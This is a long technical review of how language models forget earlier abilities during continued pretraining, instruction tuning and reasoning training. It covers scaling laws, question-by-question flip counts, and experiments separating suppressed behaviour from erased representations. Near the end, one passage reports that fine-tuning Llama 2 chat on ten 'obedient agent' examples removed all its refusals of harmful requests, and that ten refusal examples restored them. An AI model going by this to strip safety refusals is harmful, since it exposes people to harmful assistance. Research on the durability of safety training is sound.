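The updates were also large. Rozière and colleagues got their best results by keeping Llama 2's original learning rate, which developers usually lower for later training. At 4 million tokens per batch, 500 billion tokens make about 125,000 updates. The learning rate for the 13-billion-parameter model rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell to a thirtieth of that, so the learning rates of all the updates sum to about 19. That is close to the 22 in the equal-token runs of Ibrahim and colleagues, although the training ratio is a quarter as high.

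The smallest model lost 1.7 points on GSM8K, which could be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. The 34-billion-parameter model lost 9.5 points, or 23% of its earlier score. That drop is far too large to be chance, and it goes against the pattern of larger models forgetting less, though the larger model also started with a higher score. Meta then trained a Python version on a further 100 billion tokens, which raised the ratio to 0.30. It scored 13.0%, 22.1% and 34.4% at the three sizes, no lower than before the extra training.

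Calculating the share lost also requires a model trained from scratch on the same mix. Meta trained one with 7 billion parameters, but Rozière and colleagues report only its training loss, which ended at the level Code Llama's had reached about halfway through its run. Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens of pretraining therefore gave a head start of about 240 billion tokens on the code-heavy mix. The share lost would be 0.12, 0.14 and 0.23 for the three sizes if the from-scratch model could solve no math problems, and higher if it could solve some.

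### What else changed

Code Llama differs from Llama 2 in more than its training data. For three of the four sizes, Meta split up most documents to teach the model to fill in missing code from the text on either side. In all four sizes, the main Code Llama model also had a training stage on sequences of 16,384 tokens, four times the usual length, with a change to how the model encodes position. The fill-in training and the long-sequence stage each slightly lowered scores on short coding tasks, so they may also account for some of the loss in math. However, the 34-billion-parameter model skipped the fill-in training and still lost the most in math.

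Meta reports that Code Llama's assistant versions were about as helpful in general conversation as Llama 2's. But Meta had first fine-tuned them on the instruction data collected for Llama 2, which may have restored helpfulness that the code training had removed. Meta measured helpfulness with Llama 2's own reward model, and Rozière and colleagues advise caution about the result.

The ratios for the Qwen models probably overstate how much new text they saw. According to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers*, Qwen2.5's original pretraining already included data from the math and code collections used to train its specialist versions. Text that a model has already seen should change it less than text in a new language would.

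Developers also choose which benchmarks to publish, and these may show little about forgetting. Faroz continued pretraining a 125-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of educational web text. The headline result is a relative gain of 8.1% on MMLU, but the score rose only from 23.0% to 24.9%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Scores on a pronoun resolution test and a reading comprehension test fell by 3.0% and 5.2% of their starting values.

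The Nvidia model's rise on MMLU is more convincing because its score started well above chance. The model's average accuracy across benchmarks also rose, from 48.9% to 56.8%. Continued pretraining at a ratio of 0.13 can therefore improve general ability. But a model's average can rise even when it starts missing questions it used to answer correctly, as comparisons of Qwen2.5 with its code and math versions show.

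### The learning rate for a longer run

Code Llama kept its original learning rate, but *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is often too high. Zhou, Diao and colleagues looked for a rule that sets the learning rate and batch size from the planned amount of training. They trained models with 100 million and 500 million active parameters at nine combinations of the two settings. As the computing budget grew, the best learning rate fell and the best batch size rose.

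A pretrained model doesn't start from zero, so Zhou and colleagues convert its earlier training into an equivalent amount of compute. They measure its loss L on the new data and ask how much compute a model trained from scratch on that data would need to reach the same loss:

equivalent compute = ( α / (L − L₀) )^(1/γ)

L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and α and γ come from the small models. The method adds the compute planned for continued pretraining and reads the best settings off the fitted curve. It resembles the compute multiplier of Marek and colleagues, but uses loss on the new text instead of the old.

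They tested the rule on two larger models, a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token.

| | Dense, 8 billion parameters | Mixture-of-experts, 3 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 6 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
| Continued pretraining | 55 billion tokens | 55 billion tokens |
| Training ratio in tokens | 0.009 | 0.011 |
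| Equivalent compute of the original pretraining | 0.7 × 10²¹ operations | 1.2 × 10²¹ operations |
| Compute of continued pretraining | 2.1 × 10²¹ operations | 0.67 × 10²¹ operations |
| Ratio in equivalent compute | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| Predicted best learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average benchmark score at that rate | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| Average benchmark score at 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 47.6 | 50.8 |

For the dense model, later training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining but three times as much equivalent compute. The run is therefore far below an overwriting ratio near 1 when measured in tokens, but well above it when measured in equivalent compute.

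Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁴ lowered most scores, including those on code, even though the training mix contained code. The dense model fell from 60.3% to 53.8% on MMLU and from 29.8% to 18.3% on a set of Python problems. Both runs used the same data and ratio, so the learning rate alone caused the drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the high rate caused catastrophic forgetting, but they give no scores for the models before continued pretraining. Part of the gap may come from the models failing to learn new material.

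In the fitted curves, doubling the total compute divides the best learning rate by about 2.5 for dense models and 1.4 for mixture-of-experts models. Model size has no separate term, so a larger model gets a lower rate only because it uses more compute or starts with a lower loss. The curves extrapolate poorly to large runs. Continued pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama took roughly 4 × 10²² operations, for which the dense curve gives a best learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Meta used a rate more than 100 times higher, and the model still became much better at code.

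The rule gives the settings that reach a given loss on a mix of general text, math and code with the least compute, so it also doesn't directly protect old abilities. General text made up 82% of the training data, so loss on general text affects the result, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it separately.

### Laws for the share of general text

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, do predict general loss separately. They continued the pretraining of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens. The new text came from code, math, law, chemistry, music or medicine, in nine different proportions with general text. They fitted

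loss = E + A / N^α + B × r^η / D^β + C / (r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in continued pretraining. For general loss, r is the share of general text in the mix. Loss on the new domain has a separate fit with its own constants, where r is the share of specialist text. The last term shrinks as r grows, so more general text means lower general loss. The small constant ε, typically near 0.1, keeps that term finite when the mix has no general text.

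In one test, Que and colleagues asked how much chemistry text they could put in a 10-billion-token mix for the 1.8-billion-parameter model if general loss could rise by at most 3%. The formula gave 92.4%, which leaves 760 million tokens of general text. It predicted that general loss would rise from 2.860 to 2.946 nats, and the measured value was 2.945. The rise of about 0.08 nats increases perplexity by 9%.

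The formula can't describe forgetting that grows with later training. D appears only in the third term, which shrinks as D grows, so predicted general loss always falls with more training or, at r = 0, stays constant. In the experiments, general loss did fall when more than 10% of the mix was general text, but it rose steadily when the share was 5% or less. Que and colleagues call predictions in that lower range meaningless, since nobody would want training that makes the model worse, but that range matters most for the question of overwriting. The formula also has no term for the amount of original pretraining, so it can't give a training ratio.

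Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to find the largest share of specialist text that can be used in continued pretraining without lasting harm in *CMR Scaling Law*. They pretrained four models on 200 billion tokens each, then continued with 20 billion more, a ratio of 0.1, at a tenth of the original peak learning rate. General loss typically rose at first and then fell. They counted a share as safe if general loss ended no more than 0.05 nats above its starting value and had begun to fall before the run ended. The largest safe share of financial text was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 47.8% for one with 3.1 billion. All four models had the same amount of pretraining, so longer pretraining can't explain why the larger ones tolerated more. For scientific papers, which made up about 10% of the original corpus, the smallest model's limit was 36.7%.

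The fitted limit also rises with the length of the run. Gu and colleagues speculate that it would approach 100% with unlimited training, which would mean that longer later training does less harm. An overwriting ratio would imply the opposite, but the experiments give little support to this speculation. General loss may have fallen late in these runs because the mix still included fresh general text and the models had been trained on only 200 billion tokens. Que and colleagues found no such recovery with 5% general text or less.

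### Ratios reached in practice

The released models reached ratios of later to earlier training of 0.25 to 0.5 for Code Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder and, if mid-training counts as later training, 0.4 for SmolLM3. None of their reported general scores fell to the level of guessing. Code Llama 34B kept more than three quarters of its math score at 0.25, which rules out the claim that a ratio of 0.1 is enough to overwrite every kind of ability under every training recipe. These models can't test whether there is a turning point near equal amounts of earlier and later training, because all of them stayed at 0.5 or below.

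These results also don't show that a ratio of 0.25 or 0.5 is harmless. Developers tune the mix and learning rate to prevent losses, and they are less likely to release a model whose general scores collapsed. General text made up 7% of Code Llama's 500 billion tokens. In the D-CPT experiments, general loss kept rising with 5% general text and fell with more than 10%, so the same amount of training without general text might have done far more damage. The scores measure abilities such as math and factual knowledge. A humanlike way of speaking or reacting could fade without lowering them, and none of these developers measured whether it did.

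## Question-by-question losses: facts, skills and formats in about 30 model pairs

An average score can hide many changed answers, as Kalajdzievski's science test showed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They collected about 30 pairs of released models, each pair consisting of one model before and after a stage of later training, and gave both versions the same questions from 12 benchmarks. They sorted the questions into nine subject groups. The conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), adds six math tests in which the model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list. Unless stated otherwise, the results here come from that version's appendix tables.

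### Counting answers that flip

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong during later training, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right.

On multiple-choice questions, some flips are only luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. Its wrong guesses are then k − 1 times as common as its lucky ones, which gives

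lucky answers = wrong answers / (k − 1)

A model that scores 80% on four-option questions gets 20% wrong, so it presumably guessed another 6.7% correctly and knew 73.3%. Harmon and colleagues then estimate how many right answers would turn wrong by chance:

chance flips = lucky answers before × wrong answers after

If the score falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 6.7% × 30%, or 2% of the questions, so a raw loss of 10% becomes a corrected loss of 8%. The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.

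The raw loss of 10% is also only a minimum, which holds if no wrong answer became right. The same two scores could result from a raw loss of up to 30%, partly offset by gains of 20%.

The correction probably removes too little. It multiplies by the overall error rate, but a model that still doesn't know an answer guesses wrong 75% of the time. If a model scored 80% before and after training, knew exactly the same answers and guessed at the rest, about 5% of its answers would change from right to wrong, and the formula would remove only 1.3 points of that. In practice the error seems smaller. INTELLECT-2, a model that Harmon and colleagues believe hardly changed during its reinforcement learning, shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Weaker models guess more, so they probably show more forgetting even when they have lost no knowledge, and losses of 2% or 3% are hard to tell from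 no loss.

Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count, which included only answers that agreed across two runs of the same model. The two counts correlated strongly, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the main results.

### Losses by stage of training

| Later training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
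| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5% | 8.2–11.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0% | 7.4–9.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| | Three R1-Distill models, 7B to 32B | 6.0–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
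| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| | Three OpenThinker models, 7B and 32B | 2.9–12.6% | 5.3–9.7% |
| | Nemotron code reasoning, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7% | 5.8–6.7% |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out long solutions through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. A base model has not yet gone through either.

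Continued pretraining on code or math lost more previously correct answers than it gained new ones. Instruction tuning gained and lost about equally, and reasoning training of base models usually gained more than it lost. With small datasets, reasoning training changed little outside math. With large ones, forgetting ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the range, though models trained only on math or code forgot more than those trained on a mixture.

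OpenMath2 lost the most. The share of answers it truly knew, as estimated by the guessing formula, fell from 54.5% to 21.1%, a loss of more than half. The study lists it among models that started as assistants, but its starting scores are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model, so the comparison appears to start from the base model.

These results give little support to a fixed overwriting ratio. Qwen2.5-Coder's continued pretraining was about 0.31 times the size of its original pretraining, compared with 0.06 for Qwen2.5-Math, yet the 7B Coder model forgot 7.6% and the Math model 12.9%. How far the parameters moved predicts the losses no better. Harmon and colleagues measured the size of the parameter change relative to the size of the starting parameters, and among three models, the one that moved least forgot most. The change was 87% for the 7B Coder model, which forgot 7.6%; about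 20% for OpenThinker3, which forgot 8.4%; and 1.8% for the first OpenThinker, which forgot 12.6%. This fits the formula of Watts and colleagues, in which damage depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance.

Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, forgot 5.4%, and the 32B R1-Distill model, fine-tuned from the same starting point on another reasoning model's outputs, forgot 6.0%. By contrast, *Retaining by Doing* reports that reinforcement learning consistently caused less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models, while teaching the target task at least as well. Its direct comparison better isolates the effect of the training method, because released models also differ in their data and amount of training.

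### Which kinds of knowledge were lost

Three of the 32B models started from the same base model, so their losses by subject can be compared directly. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of answers lost and the second is the percentage gained.

| Group | Known before | Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5-Instruct | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 78.9% | 8.8 / 5.6 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.7 / 2.9 |
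| Knowledge | 69.4% | 3.8 / 12.4 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 13.2 / 9.0 |
| Language | 60.2% | 7.4 / 7.8 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 7.9 / 9.7 |
| Commonsense | 79.5% | 7.5 / 6.3 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 3.2 / 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 81.9% | 5.2 / 2.1 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 3.1 / 6.3 |
| Science and technology | 69.7% | 5.7 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 2.2 / 13.8 |
| Logic | 74.4% | 8.4 / 5.3 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 |
| Math, multiple choice | 64.4% | 7.8 / 3.4 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
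| Math, written answers | 18.7% | 10.0 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 18.6 | 1.1 / 54.8 |

After instruction tuning and reasoning training, culture and knowledge lost the most, while math and logic gained. QwQ lost about 20% of the culture questions its base model had answered correctly, but 2% of the multiple-choice math questions. Even a single training run therefore has no one ratio at which prior behavior disappears.

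The groups cover less than their names suggest. Culture consists of two tasks, judging whether statements about sports are plausible and recommending films. Knowledge combines two small sets of general questions with counting objects and understanding short stories. Most of the questions about history, law, geography, biology and medicine are in the liberal arts and the science and technology groups, where these three models lost 2% to 6%. The results are therefore weak evidence that facts in general fade faster than skills.

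Some of the gains may also come from how the models were tested. On MMLU, which supplies most of the liberal arts and science questions, base models had to answer directly, while the further trained models reasoned step by step before answering. A model might reason its way to an answer it could no longer recall. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to better use of existing knowledge, not to new knowledge.

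Controlled experiments separate facts from other kinds of learning more cleanly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it already knew well, which could teach it only the form of the task, and facts it didn't know. They tested forgetting on other facts the model knew well, which they had kept out of the training. Fine-tuning on the unknown facts made the model forget some of these, which the researchers regard as a source of its hallucinations.

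How a model learned something also affects how long it retains it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites work by Chang and colleagues in which facts that a model had seen in identical wording faded faster than facts it had seen paraphrased. The paper's own experiments found a similar fragility in math skill. Models trained on repeated math solutions fell well below their base model after a further stage of training, but recovered their math after brief training on unrelated chat responses. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed and then returned without any replay. Whether it returned depended on how the old facts related to the new ones, so facts do not disappear at a universal rate.

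### Right answers in the wrong format

A coder model asked who was president of the United States may follow its answer with code or put the answer inside the code. A program that grades multiple-choice tests looks for a pattern such as "Answer: B" on the last line. If it doesn't find the pattern, it marks the response wrong even when the correct name is there. The model then appears to have forgotten the fact, when it has only lost the habit of answering in the expected format.

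Harmon and colleagues show how large this effect can be. When they first gave base models the same prompts as assistants, with instructions but no examples, the specialized versions of Qwen2.5 appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when they added a few worked examples to show the format. They used prompts with examples for all base models in their main results.

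Examples in the prompt don't fix every formatting problem. Some code reasoning models answered with a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers, and others assigned the correct answer to a variable and printed it. Harmon and colleagues had a second language model judge each response against the question and the correct answer. This reduced the apparent losses of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the worst of the models trained from a base, but left the general trends unchanged. That model also sometimes wrote random text in several languages, a failure that better grading can't fix.

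Losing a format is still a change in behavior, and it is a real defect for a user who needs a short answer. But it needs a different explanation and remedy from losing a fact, since a few examples in a prompt can restore a habit more easily than they can supply missing knowledge. *CapTrack* (2026) makes a similar distinction by testing separately what a model can do, what it does by default and how well it follows required formats. A humanlike manner belongs to the second category, and most of the benchmarks that Harmon and colleagues used test the first.

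### Do larger models forget more?

In the laboratory experiments described so far, larger models usually forgot less. The same is mostly true of the released models. Each percentage in parentheses is the loss as a share of what the model could answer correctly before the later training.

| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8% (13%) | 7.6% (13%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.4% (9%) |
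| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 8.5% (17%) | 8.2% (14%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.7% (9%) |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.0% (27%) | 10.9% (19%) | 8.9% (13%) | 8.4% (12%) |
| Reasoning training, s1.1 | – | 7.7% (12%) | 5.3% (7%) | 3.9% (5%) |

In continued pretraining, larger models lose a steadily smaller share of their prior knowledge, though the raw loss doesn't fall steadily with model size. Part of this pattern could be noise, because larger models know more answers and so make fewer guesses that can flip between right and wrong.

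In 2023, Luo and colleagues reported the opposite. According to Harmon and colleagues, Luo's group fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on one task after another and found that larger models forgot more, with drops of about 10% on MMLU. One possible reason is that small models have little to lose. A model that scores 30% on four-option questions can drop only five points before it reaches chance, while one that scores 50% can drop 25. Dividing losses by prior knowledge, as in the table, would test this explanation. The training also differed, since Harmon and colleagues studied finished products, which developers had tuned to keep their general abilities.

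Larger models can preserve differences from before fine-tuning better on one measure and worse on another. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of data, fine-tuned them on instructions, and tested whether the mixtures that did best before fine-tuning also did best afterwards. For accuracy, the average correlation was 0.49 in the small models and 0.59 in the large ones. For confidence, the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer, it was 0.66 in the small models and 0.41 in the large ones. Each correlation is uncertain because there were only nine mixtures per size, and it describes how the models ranked, not how much any one of them forgot.

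### How each measure can mislead

A model can lose a rare behavior with almost no change in its perplexity on old text. Suppose the behavior depends on one token in a thousand, and later training cuts that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss at that position rises by 4.5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0045 nats, which increases perplexity by less than half a percent.

Perplexity can also indicate forgetting when behavior stays the same. If the probability of every correct token falls from 0.90 to 0.81, the average loss rises by about 0.1 nats. But each of those tokens is still the model's first choice, so a model that always picks its first choice would write the same text. The average loss would rise by the same amount if one token in 45 fell from 0.9 to 0.01 and the rest didn't change, but then the model would lose whatever depended on those tokens. A rise in nats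 therefore doesn't show what share of behavior was lost unless we also know where in the text it occurred.

The continued-pretraining runs covered earlier show the same mismatch. After training on SlimPajama, Ibrahim and colleagues' larger model predicted old text worse but scored higher on benchmarks. Training on German raised their smaller model's loss on old text 11 times as much as training on legal text raised Nemotron's general loss, yet Nemotron's benchmark average fell further. This second comparison is rough because the benchmarks differed.

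Kalajdzievski's measure counts a corrected mistake as forgetting. Suppose the old model gave Sydney a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia, and the new model gives Sydney 0.05 and Canberra 0.9. The measure rises from 0.51 to 3.00 nats, which looks like severe forgetting.

This measure can also miss the loss of a tendency that was never the model's first choice. Suppose a model expressed frustration in 20% of its replies to a hard task and began the other 80% neutrally. If training reduces the frustrated replies to 1%, the measure falls from 0.22 to 0.01 nats, as though the model had become more like the original. KL divergence would be about 0.43 nats, which would reveal a change but not which tendency had disappeared.

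Benchmark averages hide losses that gains offset. Instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of answers that the model truly knew from 54.5% to 55.1%, yet 10.8% of the answers flipped from right to wrong, even after correcting for guessing. A change in format can also lower an average and be mistaken for forgetting, as the coder models show.

Question-by-question comparisons show changes that averages hide, but they are still affected by flaws in the test. Guessing and rigid grading can produce false losses. Multiple-choice questions can also hide real losses, because a model may recognize an answer among four options that it could no longer produce without seeing them. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model has lost the underlying knowledge, as *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) points out.

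The greater difficulty in using flips to study humanlike character is that they require a right answer, and there is none for whether a model should refer to "our ancestors". Harmon and colleagues ran into a related problem with tests of truthfulness and safety. A base model needs worked examples in the prompt to answer in a usable format, but on these tests the examples would influence the tendencies being tested. They therefore left the safety group out of every comparison that involved a base model, although those comparisons would show which tendencies from pretraining survive.

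## Bilingual models trained on one language: quick loss of behavior, slow loss of representations

To tell whether later training has erased a behavior or only suppressed it, one has to track both the model's outputs and its internal representations. Yilin Luo, Jin Hwa Lee, Andrew Saxe and Antonio Sclocchi did this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial language, and later on English and French, then fine-tuned them without part of the language. The omitted part soon disappeared from the outputs, but its representations lasted much longer.

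### A language with known rules

A sequence in the artificial language begins as one of 24 symbols. Each round of rules replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols, so the sequence has 16 tokens after four rounds. In the main experiment, each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs, chosen at random. The six pairs are synonyms, since they all stand for the same symbol. No pair stands for two different symbols, so software can trace any finished sequence back to the rules that produced it.

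Each sequence involves 15 such choices, so the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, different sequences. The model had 12.6 million parameters and trained on next-token prediction for a million steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

For fine-tuning, Luo, Lee and colleagues deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol in every round and generated new sequences with the rest. Only one in 32,768 of the old sequences is still possible under the reduced grammar. Fine-tuning did not explicitly penalize the deleted rules and included no replay. It lasted up to 10 million steps, for a training ratio of up to 10.

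### Outputs and hidden states

For the first probe, the model generated 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, and the researchers counted how often it used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it did so about half the time.

The second probe compares the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes its next prediction, for two versions of a sequence. The first version is built from kept rules, and the second replaces one pair with a deleted synonym. A pretrained model treats synonyms alike, so the similarity is close to 1. If the model no longer recognizes the deleted pair as a synonym, the similarity falls toward the value for two unrelated symbols.

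The share of deleted rules in the output fell from half to nearly zero early in fine-tuning. The similarity of the hidden states stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to fall. In between, the model almost never wrote the deleted rules but could still use them. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible when the context contained deleted rules and the next token followed a kept one, and they got worse only when the hidden states changed.

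Prompting did not bring the deleted rules back. Given the first half of a sequence in which about half the rules were deleted ones, the fine-tuned model usually continued correctly, with kept rules. Much later in fine-tuning, it often wrote second halves that didn't fit the first, because it could no longer tell which symbol the first half stood for.

Suppression also took longer for rules that connect distant tokens. The time grew by a factor of about 1.7 per level of the grammar, so the top-level rules took about five times as long as the bottom ones. Luo, Lee and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning demands a smaller change in each next-token probability when the rule spans a longer distance. Their calculation assumes that the model's features stay fixed, and it explains the timing only at the bottom level. The pattern at higher levels is still unexplained.

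### A steady push and accumulated noise

The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate. With Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. If all the steps point the same way, the distance after t steps is

distance = η × t

If the direction is random, most steps cancel. The squared distance then grows by about η² per step, which gives

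distance = η × √t

Solving for the number of steps needed to move a distance d gives

steps with a steady push = d / η

steps with noise = (d / η)²

Suppose a parameter has to move by 0.01:

| Learning rate | Steps with a steady push | Steps with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 33 | 1,100 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 333 | 111,000 |

Luo, Lee and colleagues propose that a steady push drives suppression, because every batch lacks the deleted rules, and that noise drives erasure, because nothing in the new data either preserves the old representations or pushes against them. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ makes the steady movement take 3.3 times as long and the random movement 11 times as long.

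They tested this by fine-tuning at the three learning rates in the table. The curves for deleted rules in the output coincided when plotted against steps times the learning rate, and those for the hidden states coincided when plotted against steps times the learning rate squared. Late in training, the parameters' distance from their pretrained values grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

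The researchers also trained with a loss that ignored any wrong token whose score was already far below the top score. This removed the constant pressure to lower the probability of deleted rules, and their share of the output leveled off at a small value. The hidden states still deteriorated as fast as with the original loss, so continued suppression did not cause the deterioration.

Earlier theory predicts the same pair of exponents for a simpler optimizer. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyzes plain gradient descent on random batches with a very small learning rate η. The parameters reach a region of low loss in about 1/η steps and then drift through it over about 1/η² steps. The drift has a systematic part as well as a random one, so the exponent alone doesn't prove that representations erode by a pure random walk.

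These results can be consistent with those of Rofin and colleagues, who saw representations change fastest at the start of fine-tuning. They measured the angle between the main directions of the hidden states before and after fine-tuning. If all hidden states rotate together, that angle grows, but the differences between the states, which the synonym probe tests, survive.

### Weight decay and a pull toward the old parameters

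Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, a parameter moves most of the way to zero in about 1/(η × λ) steps, or 100,000 steps when η is 10⁻⁴ and λ is 0.1. When this was less time than noise would take to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner, but the behavior was suppressed at the same speed.

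The decay time grows as 1/η, while the noise time grows as 1/η², so at a low enough learning rate, weight decay should erase representations before noise does. The researchers didn't test this by varying both settings together.

They also tried the reverse, pulling each parameter a small fraction of the way back to its pretrained value at every step. A strong enough pull preserved the representations through the whole run, but the deleted rules still disappeared from the output. Suppressing a behavior takes only a small change in the parameters, and the fine-tuning gradient can maintain that change against the pull. A model can therefore stop showing a behavior indefinitely without losing the representations that support it.

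### English and French

For a more natural test, Luo, Lee and colleagues machine-translated web documents sentence by sentence and rebuilt each document with the language of every sentence chosen at random. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on this mixture for 100,000 steps of 32,768 tokens (3.28 billion tokens), then on English alone for another 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the ratio of later to earlier training reached 1.

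French disappeared from the model's free writing well before step 100. To test its representations, the researchers compared the hidden states for a French sentence and for the same sentence with its inner words shuffled. The more similar the two states are, the less the model represents French word order. The states began to converge rapidly only after step 100.

The researchers also retrained copies of the model on the bilingual mixture, starting from different points in the English-only run:

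| English-only steps | Tokens | Training ratio | Relearning French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 million | 0.001 | almost immediate |
| 1,000 | 33 million | 0.01 | much slower, close to a model that had only ever seen English |
| 100,000 | 3.28 billion | 1 | likewise |

Another control measured how much a relevant French context improved predictions of the next French sentence, compared with unrelated French text. Until about step 100, the relevant context helped as much as it did in English. By the end of the run, it helped little more than in a model that had never trained on French.

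The model had lost most of its usable French by a training ratio of about 0.01. Runs without weight decay, runs that kept French and removed English, and an English–Turkish pair all gave similar results. However, the gap between suppression and erasure was much narrower than in the artificial language. The experiments used a single learning rate, so they did not test whether noise causes the slow loss in natural language. Unlike the reduced grammar, English text gave the model something new to learn, and that learning could have damaged its French directly.

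The grammar experiments also show that slow relearning doesn't by itself prove erasure. The time to relearn a deleted rule rose steadily during fine-tuning, even while the representations were intact, because the model gave the rule less and less probability, which retraining first had to reverse. Rules at the bottom level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, since a new model learns them in very few steps. The relearning test is more reliable when relearning is fast, which suggests that something survived.

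### A limited result on released models

Luo, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two released models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files rewritten in a single style without changing what the programs did. One version of the data used four-space indentation throughout, and another used only one of Python's three ways of inserting values into text. They trained for 30,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 18 trillion used to pretrain Qwen2.5.

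The researchers report a similar separation only "in limited cases", and indentation is a narrow habit compared with a language or a manner of speaking. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that the two timescales also occur in large models.

All the main experiments concern narrowing, which means fine-tuning on a restricted part of what the model already knew. When the researchers instead replaced one level of grammar rules with new random ones, the model first lost the use of that level and those above it, then relearned the structure much more slowly. They did not establish whether the old representations disappeared.

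### Other evidence of reversible forgetting

Several groups had already found that lost abilities can return. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Kotha and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore capabilities lost in fine-tuning. But in the grammar experiment, the prompt did not return the model to its old rules, even though its representations were intact.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, named the effect and measured it with invented biographies. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

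To see whether the facts survived, they briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves covered different people, so a model that had lost the facts could not have recovered them from this retraining. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% for copies taken in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies taken at the end. The learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁶, a two-hundredth of the initial pretraining rate, and the 1/η² rule would predict slow erasure at such a low rate.

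The same thing happened with refusals. Llama 2 7B chat refused every harmful request in a test, but after training on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent, it refused none. Training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) suggests that the two kinds of loss come from different changes inside the model. When a model learned new facts, the hidden states of its old facts all moved in one shared direction, which pushed every prediction toward the new answers. The old facts kept their positions relative to one another, so the shift hid them without destroying them. Changes specific to each fact built up more slowly and caused lasting loss.

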